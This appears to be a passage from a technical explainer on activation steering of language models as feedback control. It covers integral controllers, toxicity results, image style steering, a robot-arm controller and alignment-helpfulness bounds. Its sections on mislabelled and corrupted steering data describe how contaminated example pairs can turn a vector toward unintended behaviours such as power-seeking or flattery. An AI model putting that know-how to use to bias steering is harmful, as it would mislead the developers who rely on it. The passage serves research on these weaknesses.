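The integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that steering can reach. The paper's general proof contains a sign error, and its stability condition is too weak. If layers reversed the direction of a push, the integral term could make the gap grow. The argument still holds for the one-number loop with a positive a, and Nguyen and colleagues observed that layers preserved the direction in their setting.

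Skifstad and colleagues call the method effectively open-loop because it computes all its vectors in advance from stored examples and makes no extra correction when a new prompt pushes the activations off course.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop steering during generation. At each token, the method measures how far the activation falls short of a target. It uses this shortfall and a running average of recent ones to set the probability of applying a push of fixed size, so a sustained drift leads to more steering than a brief lapse. The running average acts as an integral term, but because old shortfalls fade from it, it reduces the remaining offset without removing it.

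### Less toxic text and stylized images

Nguyen and colleagues tested their controller on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table compares the controller with the proportional method it extends. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and steering | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
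| Gemma2-2B, none | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, proportional | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, full controller | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, none | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, proportional | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| Llama3-8B, full controller | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

The full controller cut toxicity about eightfold, but proportional steering achieved most of that reduction. The difference between the two is about as large as the reported margins of error. In a separate test on Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off.

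The researchers also steered FLUX, an image generator, towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. They computed the vectors from 2,048 captions with and without style words and tested them on 512 others. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 1, the style became steadily stronger and the images matched their original captions less well. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, the full controller's images showed more of the style than the proportional controller's but matched the captions slightly less well.

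### Following a mislabelled target more exactly

The integral term removes error relative to a target measured from the labelled examples, so it should make a model follow labelling mistakes more exactly. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody appears to have tested it with an integral controller.

Suppose the second number in the earlier two-number activation represents flattery, and the labellers prefer flattering examples. The average for wanted text might then be (5, 3) instead of (5, 2), which makes the steering vector (4, 1). A proportional controller that closes three quarters of the gap adds 3 units of politeness and 0.75 units of flattery. An integral controller leaves no offset, so it adds the full 4 and 1. The ratio of flattery to politeness is the same, but the total amount of flattery is higher. As with S + T = 1, a loop that tracks its target more closely also reproduces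 more of the target's error.

Random mislabelling, by contrast, weakens the signal but on average keeps its direction, as flipped preference labels do. With 20% of the pairs swapped, the vector is 60% as long. A larger coefficient can restore the length of a fixed vector. But if a controller aims for the average activation of the wanted examples, the swaps move its target. In the original example, the target's first number falls from 5 to 4.2, and a higher gain only brings the model closer to 4.2.

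*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed vectors built from corrupted examples on three language models and six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, with 800 pairs of examples for each. Steering mostly tolerated corruption of up to 10–20% of the pairs, but more could weaken it badly. Swapping labels mainly shortened the vector, as the calculation predicts. When the researchers replaced pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering often made the model show it.

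Using about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 made the results less variable but didn't remove the effect of corruption. A more robust average, which gives less weight to unusual activations, repaired much of the damage. It was less reliable when the intended and unintended behaviours were similar, and sometimes it discounted the correct examples. If flattering answers resemble polite ones, a preference for flattery could be hard to filter out for the same reason.

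Two other results fit this difference between random and systematic errors. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains a classifier to decide how strongly to steer each activation. When heavy random noise made its training data uninformative, the classifier steered everything at about half strength. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the model's failures were concentrated in one class, so contrasting them with its successes produced a vector that mainly favoured a particular answer label and did not capture better reasoning. Tracking such a vector more precisely would strengthen the preference for that label.

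### A robot controller with a cap

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Babu, Kotevska and colleagues steered a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They selected ten neurons associated with words such as "up" and "forward". At each time step, a controller compared the arm's height or speed with a target and adjusted the neurons' activations.

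The researchers limited the control signal to between 0 and 20 because stronger intervention had hurt task performance. They also kept the gains low because noise in the error signal can disproportionately affect the derivative term. The table shows average success across four sets of simulated tasks. The researchers trained the last controller with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task.

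| Steering | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed | Average speed when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Proportional-integral-derivative | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

The feedback controllers preserved task success, but they barely changed the arm's average height or speed, and the speed stayed far below the target of 30 cm/s. They may have preserved success partly because they steered so little. On a second set of tasks, the learned controller did better, raising the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%.

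Steering at a fixed strength of 20 doesn't use a sensor, so a bad sensor can't explain its failures. In one task, a fixed push caused the failure by lifting the arm so high that it hit the top of a microwave.

### Linear gains and quadratic side effects

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive how this kind of damage grows in language models. They score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. With B₀ and P₀ as the values before steering, their bounds are

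behaviour ≥ tanh(m·α + artanh B₀)

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · (1 + c²α²/2))

The constants m and c depend on the model and the vector. The second formula leaves out two factors that make the proven bound looser. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle, so the guaranteed gain in behaviour is roughly linear there. The loss of helpfulness starts out proportional to α².

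The square comes from random changes to the model's scores for possible answers. The model turns these scores into probabilities with an exponential, which grows more when a score rises than it shrinks when the score falls by the same amount. If a wrong answer's score moves up or down by 0.2 relative to the right one, its weight increases by 2% on average, and if the score moves by 0.4, the average increase is 8%.

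The next table uses m = 0.5 and c = 0.4, with B₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 80%.

| Steering coefficient α | Behaviour at least | Correct answers at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 79% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 31% |

The first theorem assumes that the total change at the model's last layer separates aligned answers from misaligned ones by a clear margin. The second assumes that the same change has a random effect on the most likely answers to unrelated questions. If a steering vector directly interfered with a skill, helpfulness could fall faster.

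In tests on Llama 2 13B, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. Programming ability also peaked near zero steering and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. The curves matched the predicted shapes when the researchers fitted the constants to the results. However, the fitted values of m were 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. The experiment therefore supports the predicted shapes more strongly than it supports calculating a safe coefficient in advance.

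Later evidence shows that developers can avoid some of the side effects by choosing when to steer. Eshraghi and colleagues applied a toxicity-reducing vector to Gemma 2 2B while it followed ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 41.2, and two AI judges preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones only 43% to 45% of the time. When the closed-loop method steered about half of the tokens, perplexity was 23.9 and the judges preferred the steered answers about 56% of the time. Steering a random half of the tokens gave a perplexity of 30.2. In separate tests on emotional tone, the closed-loop method achieved about 90% of the effect of full steering with a moderate amount of steering.

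These side effects would occur even with correct labels and exact readings, though smaller or better-timed pushes reduce them. Sensor error is a separate problem that would move the model to the wrong target even if steering had no side effects. Reducing it requires better examples or an independent measurement. Anderson and colleagues partly separated the two problems by corrupting the labels without raising the steering coefficient. The corruption changed the behaviour that steering produced but had little effect on a 100-question test of general knowledge, so such a test could miss a vector built from badly mislabelled examples.
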